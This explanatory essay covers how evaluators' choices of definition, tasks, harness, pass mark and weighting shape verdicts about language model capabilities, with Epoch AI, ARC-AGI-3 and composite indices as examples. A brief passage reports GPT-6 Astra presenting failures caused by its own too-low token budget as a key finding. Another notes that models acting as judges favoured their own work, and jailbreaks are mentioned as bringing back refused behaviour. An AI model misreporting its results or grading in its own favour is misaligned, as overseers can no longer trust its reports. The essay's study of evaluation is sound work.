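# How evaluators' reference frames and assumptions shape judgements of language model capabilities

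## What goes into a judgement that a model can do something

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Current models can also operate other software, so a user can give one a task and leave it to work. A capability evaluation tests what such a system can and cannot do. Developers run these tests to track progress, regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to decide whether it could take over a task. The results depend partly on the model and partly on the evaluator's choices, such as what counts as doing the task, how much help the model gets, and how well the model must do it.

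In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. Hong graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. The contractor standard is evidently lower, since the same work met it but not the employee standard.

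An earlier round with slightly older models helps explain the percentages. It had 11 tasks in five areas (graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design), and models had one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, define the score as the share of items that a model's work satisfied on a rubric, the checklist that Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two leaders scored 65%, which Hong and colleagues count as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of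 the way there, because they may have satisfied the easier items. For instance, they could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

A model that satisfies eight items out of ten on every task averages 80% but completes none of them. Someone reading the November results could truthfully report that no model can do Epoch's work, that the best one gets about four-fifths of it right, or that two models can analyse a data centre as well as a contractor.

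Switching to another measure also changes the ranking. Epoch publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it, although the two models are 17 points apart on real work. In October, the older Fable 5.1 was three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the index, 166 to 169, but level with it on the work tasks.

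### From question to verdict

The simplest kind of test starts with a question, such as a multiple-choice item in graduate-level physics. The evaluator puts it in a prompt, the full text that the model receives, along with instructions about the form of the answer and perhaps a few solved examples. A rule or a reader scores the model's output, here giving one point if the letter matches the answer key, and the evaluator averages the points over all the questions. A computer can handle every step up to this point. Somebody then gives a verdict on what the model can do. That verdict is an inference from a result such as "it got 55% of these right", and it needs premises beyond the average.

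Even a model's average score can change with the settings of the test. In 2024 Epoch AI ran a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its mean score was 55%, give or take 3 points, compared with a published score of 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in test settings but could not say exactly which ones, because people who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words.

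GPQA Diamond is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most people care less about its particular questions than about something broader, such as scientific reasoning. Scientific reasoning is a construct, a quality that the test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. To test a construct, an evaluator needs an operationalisation, meaning the concrete tasks and success conditions that stand in for it.

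Two evaluators can test the same ability, such as doing office work, in quite different ways. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes some tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. In one, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker. It receives a client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return a quote as an Excel file. Epoch's own tasks are a proxy for much the same ability, but they put more weight on gathering context and judging what a piece of work needs. A model could do well on one set and badly on the other even if both were scored correctly, so it would be a mistake to report either result as a finding about office work in general.

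Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn about a similar confusion at a later stage, between a criterion and a metric. A metric is a formula that puts a number on a criterion. For example, accuracy measures correctness as the proportion of answers that match the key. An evaluator who treats the two as the same thing can no longer ask whether the formula suits the purpose.

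### Performance and competence

Performance is how closely a system's behaviour on a task meets the standard of success. Competence is the underlying capacity to meet that standard under suitable conditions. Performance and competence can differ in a school examination. A student who copies from a neighbour may hand in an excellent paper while knowing nothing about the subject, and another who knows the subject well may freeze and hand in a blank page. Both marks are accurate measures of performance, but as measures of competence the first is far too high and the second far too low.

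Something similar to each of these cases happens with models. Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark, much as a school might teach to the SAT, the American university entrance test, and that this opens a gap between the score and what the model can do elsewhere. The effect can be similar to that of cheating even when no one has cheated.

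In one of Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, although its own set-up had caused them. Human evaluators can make the same mistake if they conclude that a model can't do a task when it only lacked the room to answer.

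Evaluators can observe a model's competence only through its performance, so they have to infer what it is able to do from what it did. Philosophers have proposed formal accounts of this ability, but the plain definition is enough to show how the inference can go wrong. A model can score well for reasons other than the competence being tested, or score badly because something prevented it from using that competence.

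### The choices, in order

Carro and colleagues break an evaluation down into its parts, among them the task, the system under test and its settings, the prompt, the criteria, the evaluator, the metric and the baseline. They deliberately impose no sequence on these. A verdict does have a rough order, though, because some choices only make sense once others are in place. Nobody can set a pass mark for a capability before deciding what would count as having it. The whole set of choices makes up the evaluator's reference frame:

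1. The definition settles what would count as having the capability at all.
2. The tasks are the particular things the model has to do, and their weights settle how much each one matters to the total.
3. The background conditions are everything about the test apart from the model and the question, such as the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the number of attempts.
4. The pass mark is the score, or the degree of reliability, at which the evaluator is willing to say "it can".
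5. The comparison group is the set of people, if any, whose work serves as the yardstick.
6. The judge is whoever, or whatever, decides that an output meets the criteria.
7. The background theory covers what the evaluator takes a success or a failure to show about the model beyond the tasks themselves.

Epoch's work involves almost every kind of choice, and several, including the choice of tasks, plainly affect the outcome. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could already produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what models still cannot do, but the remaining tasks are not a representative sample of the work at Epoch, and a reader who treated them as one would underestimate the models.

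The trials also differed in how much feedback the models received. In an earlier trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the model received two rounds of comments on one task and worked alone on the rest. The October models received no comments. A model that writes a mediocre draft but revises it well would look better with comments, and an office that normally reviews drafts might find a test that includes them more realistic.

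Hong found that the models, when acting as judges, preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had let the models do the grading, the results would probably have made them look better than they were. Carro and colleagues give the usual advice that a model acting as evaluator should not be the model under test or come from the same family.

### Dependence on choices is not arbitrariness

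The evidence so far supports the claim that a verdict on a model's capability depends on choices which an evaluator can state and other people can check. One such choice is whether to apply the employee standard, by which a piece of work may fail, or the contractor standard, by which the same work may succeed. It does not follow that the verdict is a matter of taste, or that there is no fact about whether the model can analyse a data centre.

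The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where an object's speed depends on the frame in which it is measured. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both descriptions are correct, and they seem to conflict only when someone leaves out what the speed is relative to. Once the frame is fixed, there is one right answer, and anyone with the right instruments can find it.

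Verdicts about models work in much the same way. "Fable can analyse a data centre" and "Fable cannot analyse a data centre" could both be true of the same piece of work if the first means "as well as a contractor" and the second means "as well as Epoch requires of an employee". Once the frame was fixed, Epoch could not choose the result. Of the six models tested, only two, both Claude models, reached the contractor's level. An evaluator who wanted GPT-6.2 Astra to be among them would have had to change the frame, and a reader who knew the frame could have noticed the change.

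The comparison with physics is imperfect because all frames in uniform motion are equally good for doing mechanics, whereas some frames for judging a model suit the purpose of the judgement better than others. A firm that plans to use a model's analyses without reviewing them needs something like the employee standard. If it only wants a draft for an analyst to correct, the contractor standard may be more informative. People who disagree about a standard can therefore go beyond their preferences and ask what decision depends on the judgement and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

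Some judgements depend partly on taste. The pass mark in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* was that the product be "good enough for me to want to use it in practice", which depends on what one person wants. Taste also affects judgements of graphic design. Epoch's reviewers found a chart by Fable 5.1 cluttered beside the clean one that an Epoch designer had made, and a reviewer with other habits might have judged it less harshly. But both judgements are in the open, so a reader can compare the two charts, or give them to another grader and count how often the graders agree. A reader who wants different things from a finished product can apply a different pass mark to the same output.

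The 2024 result on GPQA Diamond is more troubling than either of these, although its questions come with an answer key and leave no room for subjective marking. Two parties got scores ten points apart and could not trace the difference, because the scores were reported without the settings that might have explained it. Reporting such choices does not make them good ones, but it lets others find out if a test was poorly designed.

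## What it means for a model to have a capability

Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond was 55%, while the published score was 65%. Both can measure what the model was able to do only if ability is just a score under particular settings. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin defined capability as more than such a score, and Carro and colleagues later adopted their definition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because the definition does not assume that a language model wants or intends anything.

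The definition covers general abilities. In this sense, "Jian can hit a home run" can be true even if Jian misses the next pitch. Likewise, a model may be able to add and still get one sum wrong.

### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin begin with a test that is easy to fault. An evaluator runs the model once, on one question under one set of conditions, and the model counts as having the capability only if it answers correctly. They apply the test to a person, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The evaluator hands him one forged vase, and he calls it a forgery.

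Kevin could have got that right by tossing a coin. Testing him on many vases would give better evidence, so an account of capability has to include reliability. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks each token at random from its vocabulary, with equal probability. It could produce any answer that a real model could. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would give a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. If it did so on a one-question test, and one success were enough, the evaluator would have to credit it with the ability. The number of successes needed depends on the task, and for something like hate speech a single one may be a concern.

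Kevin might also know a great deal about vases and still fail because the room is dark or something has distracted him. Such conditions affect his performance but not his competence. Models are very sensitive to such conditions too. They often do better when the prompt includes a few solved examples or tells them to reason step by step, and some "jailbreak" prompts get them to answer requests that they normally refuse. These prompts don't change the model itself, so an account of capability has to allow a model's score to change while its capability stays the same.

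The last requirement is that success should not be a coincidence. Suppose Kevin gets every vase right, in any light, because he has seen them all before and remembers the labels. Or suppose he sorts them by wear, and the forgeries in this collection happen to be the most worn. He is reliable in both cases, but his success is not evidence that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, a model's success on a test is not evidence of the capability being tested if the model has memorised the answers or found a shortcut that works on those questions.

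### The orthodox analysis and the conditional one

Harding and Sharadin think most people who build and test models use what they call the orthodox analysis. On this view, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds on the task's questions. The reliability requirement rules out lucky successes. The analysis also handles the dark room case, because a model that fails under one set of conditions might still succeed under another. But it doesn't rule out coincidence, since almost any model would succeed reliably if the prompt contained all the answers.

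Their own proposal, the conditional analysis of model abilities, adds a clause about trying. A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the questions if it tries. "Trying" here means that the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task. The idea has a long history in philosophy, where G. E. Moore and others analysed "she can do it" as "she would do it if she chose to".

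On this account, an explanation is good to the extent that it predicts what the model would have done in different circumstances. "It is adding" explains an output better than "it is repeating a number" if it better predicts what the model does when the evaluator alters the input. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a behavioural test with two conditions. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant.

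A model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57. Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, so a model that is adding should now answer 58. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" is irrelevant, so the answer should still be 57. If the words "Whatever I ask, output 57" are put before the original question, the model again gives the correct sum, but it would also answer 57 if asked to add 24 and 34. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen to answer 57, but merely rewording the prompt is likely to change the answer.

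| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Attempt at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | No |
| The same question after a request for a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably a new number | Probably a new number | No |

A model can attempt a task and still fail at it. If a model's sums always came out one too high, it would answer 58 when the correct sum was 57, then 59 after the relevant change and 58 after the irrelevant one. It would count as trying to add and failing, and that failure should count against its having the capability.

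To apply the analysis, an evaluator writes many questions and runs the model on them under several sets of conditions. She uses a test fixed in advance to check whether the model was trying when it produced each output, and discards the outputs where it was not. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the search for background conditions that bring out a model's best performance. The conditional analysis separates improvements in how often the model attempts the task from improvements in how often its attempts succeed. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt work partly by showing the model which task to attempt, whereas an instruction to reason step by step makes its attempts succeed more often.

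They read safety training in the same way. Developers use people's preferences between outputs to train models to avoid harmful answers, and the models then attempt harmful tasks much less often. But jailbreak prompts or a small amount of further training can bring the attempts back, which suggests that the models had the ability all along. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of inability. Further training does produce a new model, but if a little of it is enough to produce success, that is indirect evidence of the old model's ability.

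Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measure such tendencies separately from capabilities and call them propensities. More capability never hurts performance, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. Suppose a model has to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101. Even a slight preference for red will make it choose wrongly, although it can compare the numbers. If the blue pot held $200, the same preference would do no harm. In their experiments on six model families, propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

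A recent dispute shows how much elicitation can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of moves a player needs with the number people needed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up. That set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, the model scored 38.3%.

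OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but the model was the same in both runs, and on the conditional analysis neither 13.3% nor 38.3% could be shown to be the most it was able to do. Success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model can do something, but saying that it cannot is a claim about every set of conditions, and an evaluator only ever tries a few.

### Where the model ends and the conditions begin

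The boundary between a language model and the software around it is less clear than the boundary between a person and a room. The core of a language model is a mathematical function, fixed by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The function takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token that could come next. It can't read or write a sentence without a tokenizer to turn text into tokens and a sampling procedure to turn the scores into probabilities and pick a token. Commercial products add hidden instructions, content filters and often tools, such as a program that runs the code the model writes.

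Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations of that model. A tokenizer that never varied could count as part of the model, unlike a prompt that changes from test to test. When the surrounding software becomes very complex, they think it is better to treat the whole as a new model.

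Engineers now call this surrounding software a harness or scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures, which select the model's input, carry out its actions, and determine when to stop. An agent is then a model paired with a harness, so the same model in two harnesses is two agents.

The boundary matters because the conditional analysis requires only that *some* set of conditions work. Imagine a model that cannot multiply two twenty-digit numbers on its own but can pass them to a calculator. If the calculator counts as a background condition, the model can multiply them, since it reliably does so under that condition. The test for trying does not help here, because the answer changes with the digits and stays the same when the question is reworded. It seems better to say that the weights with a plain prompt lack the capability and that the agent that includes the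 calculator has it.

Conversely, a product can lack an ability that the model inside it has. For example, a company might put a filter that blocks all hate speech around a model that can write it.

Estimates of a model's capability can differ widely, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games when run in NVIDIA's agent system, which adds a long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had reported about 30% for Opus 5. The two runs differed in both harness and reasoning setting, and NVIDIA warns against crediting its system with the whole difference.

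ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a newer model, scored at best 62.7% on a partly private set of games with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long conversations, its best score was 99.9%. At a low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who played the games had no such help.

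OpenAI would say that retained reasoning belongs with the model, because it trains its models that way and keeps the setting on in its own products. ARC Prize varies the setting, so under Harding and Sharadin's rule it is a background condition in ARC Prize's evaluation. The two organisations also disagreed about what makes a comparison fair. ARC Prize wanted every model to face the same minimal interface. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can hold back one model more than another, just as a dim room would be unfair to whichever of two experts had worse eyesight. They think an evaluator should look for the conditions that suit each model best. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them by harness.

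The effect of the harness varies a good deal from study to study:

- Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the scaffold alone moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on a benchmark for AI assistants. He had predicted that more capable models would depend less on it, but on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.
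- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same programming benchmark in two different harnesses.
- In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of compliance with banking rules, one of four models ranked first when a reviewer checked its work and last when it could reach the rules only by searching for them. Neighbouring models were too close for the exact ranks to mean much, and another model showed no effect at all.
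- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three harness settings on AI research tasks. The best of three attempts moved by at most 0.035 on any model, and the ranking never changed.

The choice of harness may have mattered much less in *Beyond Final Scores* than on ARC-AGI-3 because the paper's harnesses were all well-developed coding tools, whereas the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness is minimal by design. If so, a score from a good harness is better evidence about the model than one from a bare interface, but an evaluator still has to check this for the task at hand.

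### Difficulties for the analysis

The behavioural test depends on the evaluator's judgement of which changes are relevant. Suppose she replaces 23 + 34 with 24 + 33. The sum is still 57, so a model that adds perfectly will give the same answer as before and appear not to be trying. To choose changes that should alter the answer, she needs to know how a competent model would respond. This is easy in arithmetic. In translation, almost any change to the text may be relevant, so she has almost no irrelevant changes for testing whether the model's output stays the same. With memorised questions, it is unclear how much rewording makes a question new.

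Harding and Sharadin restrict the changes to those that could arise when the model is used, so an evaluator must also choose which use to consider. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who sold only vases that Kevin had already memorised, he could detect forgeries in that job without having a general ability to detect them. A model that recites memorised answers can have a capability in the same narrow sense if it is never asked a new question.

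Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar point through statistics. They write a model's score on a question as

score = ability on the question + effect of the wording + random error.

An evaluator can estimate the ability only by assuming that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. Nobody knows the full range of those wordings, and a benchmark usually contains just one wording of each question, often in a single team's style. Generating more versions helps, but somebody still has to decide which of them count as natural. Two evaluators could therefore apply the same definition to the same model and disagree about what it can do, though they could trace the disagreement to which wordings each of them counted.

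The success rate is also harder to interpret when the filter removes most of the outputs. Suppose a model attempts 5 questions out of 100 and gets all 5 right. Its success rate when trying is 100%, but a model that succeeds only 55% of the time would also get five in a row right about one time in twenty. The five questions may also be the easiest. Harding and Sharadin accept that an evaluator should be wary of such results, and suggest looking at the model's internal states as well. A sensible report would give the number of attempts next to the success rate.

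The case of a model that never tries is harder still. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the model had lost the ability. Yet it might still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin borrow a remedy from work on human abilities. They require that the model have an action available to it that would usually lead to success if attempted. For a language model, they measure how available an action is by the probability of the outputs that would carry it out. Availability is then a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how improbable an action can be before the model no longer counts as able to do it.

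Behaviour also cannot separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in every possible condition. Some philosophers think that genuine understanding of language and mere skill with word patterns could be two such capabilities. When two explanations predict different behaviour, a good test can distinguish them, but any finite number of tests will leave some rival explanations that fit the results. Evidence from inside the model can narrow these down. If researchers found a part of the network that computed sums, and altering it made the answers wrong, it would be much harder to doubt that the model was adding.

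### Definitions without trying

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids these problems by defining capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% and 38.3% would then be its capabilities under two protocols. Capability in this sense is easy to check and requires no guess about what the model was trying to do. But the definition leaves no way to say that a poor set-up hid an ability the model had. Evaluators often need to know this most, for instance when deciding whether other people could get a model to do something dangerous.

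*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of behaviour across groups of similar questions. The questions in a group share the information available to the model, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. On this view, a single failure is weak evidence about a model's capability, as is a low average on a benchmark that mixes many kinds of question.

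Li and colleagues used the scheme when further training cut a model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, which made it look worse at reasoning. The training had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop. Restoring that signal, with the same training data, raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the further training. Harding and Sharadin could say that the model had kept its competence and lost only the ability to present the answer. Li and colleagues can draw the same distinction without appealing to the idea of a model trying, by sorting the failures by the form of answer the questions required.

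Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, define capability by intervention. They study models that take in text, images and video, and they break each task into interdependent steps. A model that puts photographs in the wrong order may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may have misjudged where the camera was. To find out which, they test the final step three times, once with no help, once with correct answers to the earlier steps, and once with wrong answers to them. They call the probability of success on the final step, given correct earlier answers, the model's intrinsic capability.

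Across 12 models, accuracy on cognitive tasks rose from 41% without help to 72% when the models were given correct answers to the earlier steps. This moved cognitive tasks from the weakest of four categories to second, behind perception. About three quarters of the errors on spatial and temporal tasks remained, so the models' weaknesses there seem to come more from the tasks themselves than from the earlier steps.

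This gives a more informative answer than a plain "can" or "cannot", and no one has to decide whether the model was trying. But supplying earlier answers is also a choice of background conditions, and it is a generous choice because an earlier answer may give away much of the final one. Supplying wrong answers to the earlier steps also improved the results of 10 of the 12 models on cognitive tasks, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the problem laid out in steps. The result also depends on which steps Hu and colleagues wrote into the task. If they left out a step that the model often gets wrong, its failures there will look like a lack of the final capability.

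## Which tasks are chosen and how they are weighted

A success rate is always measured on a particular set of questions. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solves 90% of arithmetic problems. If the model is almost perfect at addition but poor at multiplication, that figure depends on how many problems of each kind the evaluator included.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability knew about this problem long before anyone tested language models. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that it arises when something belongs to several classes and its probability depends on which one, called the reference class, is used to calculate it. For example, a marathon runner who smokes belongs to the class of runners and the class of smokers, which have different death rates, so an insurer estimating his chance of dying within ten years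 gets two answers.

In the arithmetic case, suppose the test has 800 additions, of which the model gets 99% right, and 200 multiplications, of which it gets 54% right. Its overall score is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%.

With 200 additions and 800 multiplications, the same model would score 63%. A user who wants to know whether it will get 4,871 × 36 right would estimate a 90% chance from the overall score on the first test and 63% from the second. The score on multiplications alone gives 54%, and the chance is lower still if the model does worse with long numbers.

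A success rate for the narrowest possible class, a single problem, has little practical use. An evaluator could run this one multiplication a thousand times and count the correct answers, but the result would cover only that problem, and a user who already has the answer to check against doesn't need the model.

Many philosophers have treated the problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues that the main rival views face versions of it too. Part of his remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The model's chance of being right is then always its chance given that the question comes from a certain set, so the scores of 90% and 63% no longer conflict. He concedes that this leaves open which conditional probability a person should act on, so a reader of the two scores still has to work out which mix of questions is closest to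 their own use.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) are more hopeful in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, arguing that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone makes a great many predictions at once, though not solve it for a single case. For instance, one forecaster might group arithmetic problems by operation and another by the length of the numbers. If their forecasts differ on many problems, an evaluator can check how often the model gets those problems right and correct whichever forecast was further off. This takes more data than many benchmarks provide.

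### Weights that reverse a ranking

The mix of tasks can also decide which of two models scores higher. For example, model A might succeed on 90% of coding tasks and 50% of letter-writing tasks, while model B succeeds on 70% of coding tasks and 80% of letter-writing tasks.

| Share of coding tasks in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 72% |
| 60% | 74% | 74% |
| 20% | 58% | 78% |

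Model A scores higher overall whenever coding makes up more than 60% of the test, so a software company and a law firm could read the same results and reasonably buy different models.

An evaluator who takes a plain average over all the questions still weights the tasks, because each kind of task counts in proportion to its number of questions. That number often depends on how easy the questions were to write or collect, which has little to do with how much the task matters.

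The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used composite score, the Intelligence Index, and its weights. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each of which counts for 25%. CritPt, a set of 40 hard physics problems, counts for 10% of the index, and so does a set of 1,000 academic questions. Solving one more physics problem therefore raises a model's index by a quarter of a point out of 100, 25 times as much as answering one more academic question correctly.

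A test's influence on the index also depends, less visibly, on how its scores are scaled. The largest test of knowledge work gives each model an Elo rating, which rises and falls with wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. To fit this rating into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. The test counts for 15% of the index, so a lead of 100 rating points is worth 0.75 index points. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 index points, as long as the result stayed within the scale, but the stated weight would still be 15%.

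The weights also change over time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved the index towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because the leading models scored too near the top for the test to separate them, and gave more weight to tests whose questions are not public. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that an earlier revision had left the top models at 50 or below. Someone comparing scores from before and after that revision might think that models had got worse. For this reason, Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* keeps the date of every set of scores it copies.

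A single number makes it easy to choose a model, but Carro and colleagues point out that it is often more important to know when and why models fail. As an alternative, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme in which a language model rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or attention, from level 0 to level 5 and above. An evaluator can then report how well the model being tested does at each level of each demand. Adding a hundred easy questions would change the average but should hardly change these results. The evaluator still has to decide which demands to include and trust the language model's ratings.

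### A test of every possible task

If any selection of tasks favours some systems over others, an evaluator might hope to escape the problem by including every task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wrote down what such a measure would look like. They start from an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

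Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
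- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones on the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is usually the best. People who write intelligence tests rely on this principle too. A person who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is marked correct, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, has a very low score on this measure because chess is only one environment, and not among the simplest.

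No computer can calculate K exactly, so Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition rather than a practical test. The formula also requires choosing a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, because the length of the shortest program depends on it. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. Legg and Hutter take this to mean that K hardly depends on the machine, but because the weight is a power of two, a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight about a millionfold.

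In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. Their version of the measure differs in some technical details, such as giving less weight to later rewards. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to get the highest possible score on the measure for a given reference machine. They proved that for any such AIXI and any positive number ε, however small, there is another reference machine on which that AIXI scores at most ε while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.

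The proof constructs an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward forever if it is any other. This environment gets 99% of the total weight, and the remaining 1% is shared among all environments in the old proportions. AIXI then gets nothing from the first part and at most 0.01 from the second, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. A companion result shows that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its score is within ε of the best possible.

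These results show what can happen with some choices of reference machine, and Leike and Hutter describe the machines behind their worst cases as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine leaves open how to choose the standard.

On a real benchmark, changing the weights can change a model's score only within limits. In the example of coding and letters, no weights could take model A below 50% or above 90%, and if A had been better at both tasks, no weights could have put B ahead. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can be better at everything when every computable environment counts, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others. A benchmark of real tasks contains few such environments, so one model can be better than another on every task.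 Their results do show, however, that mathematics alone cannot supply the right weights.

### Questions kept because models fail them

Some evaluators choose tasks based on how current models perform on them. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the organisers tested each submitted question on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple choice, they allowed one model to be right, since it could have guessed. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 questions that passed this filter, which human experts then reviewed. According to Scale Labs, the makers later used models with web search to help them remove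 questions whose answers were easy to find online.

In early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". Scores were above zero mainly because models vary from one run to the next, so a model sometimes gets a question right that it got wrong during the filtering. In roughly four out of five attempts, the models did well enough for the organisers to reject the question, so the 8% is not the share of experts' hard questions that models could answer. The four-in-five figure pools several models, so no single model need have done that well, but it gives a very different impression of the same systems.

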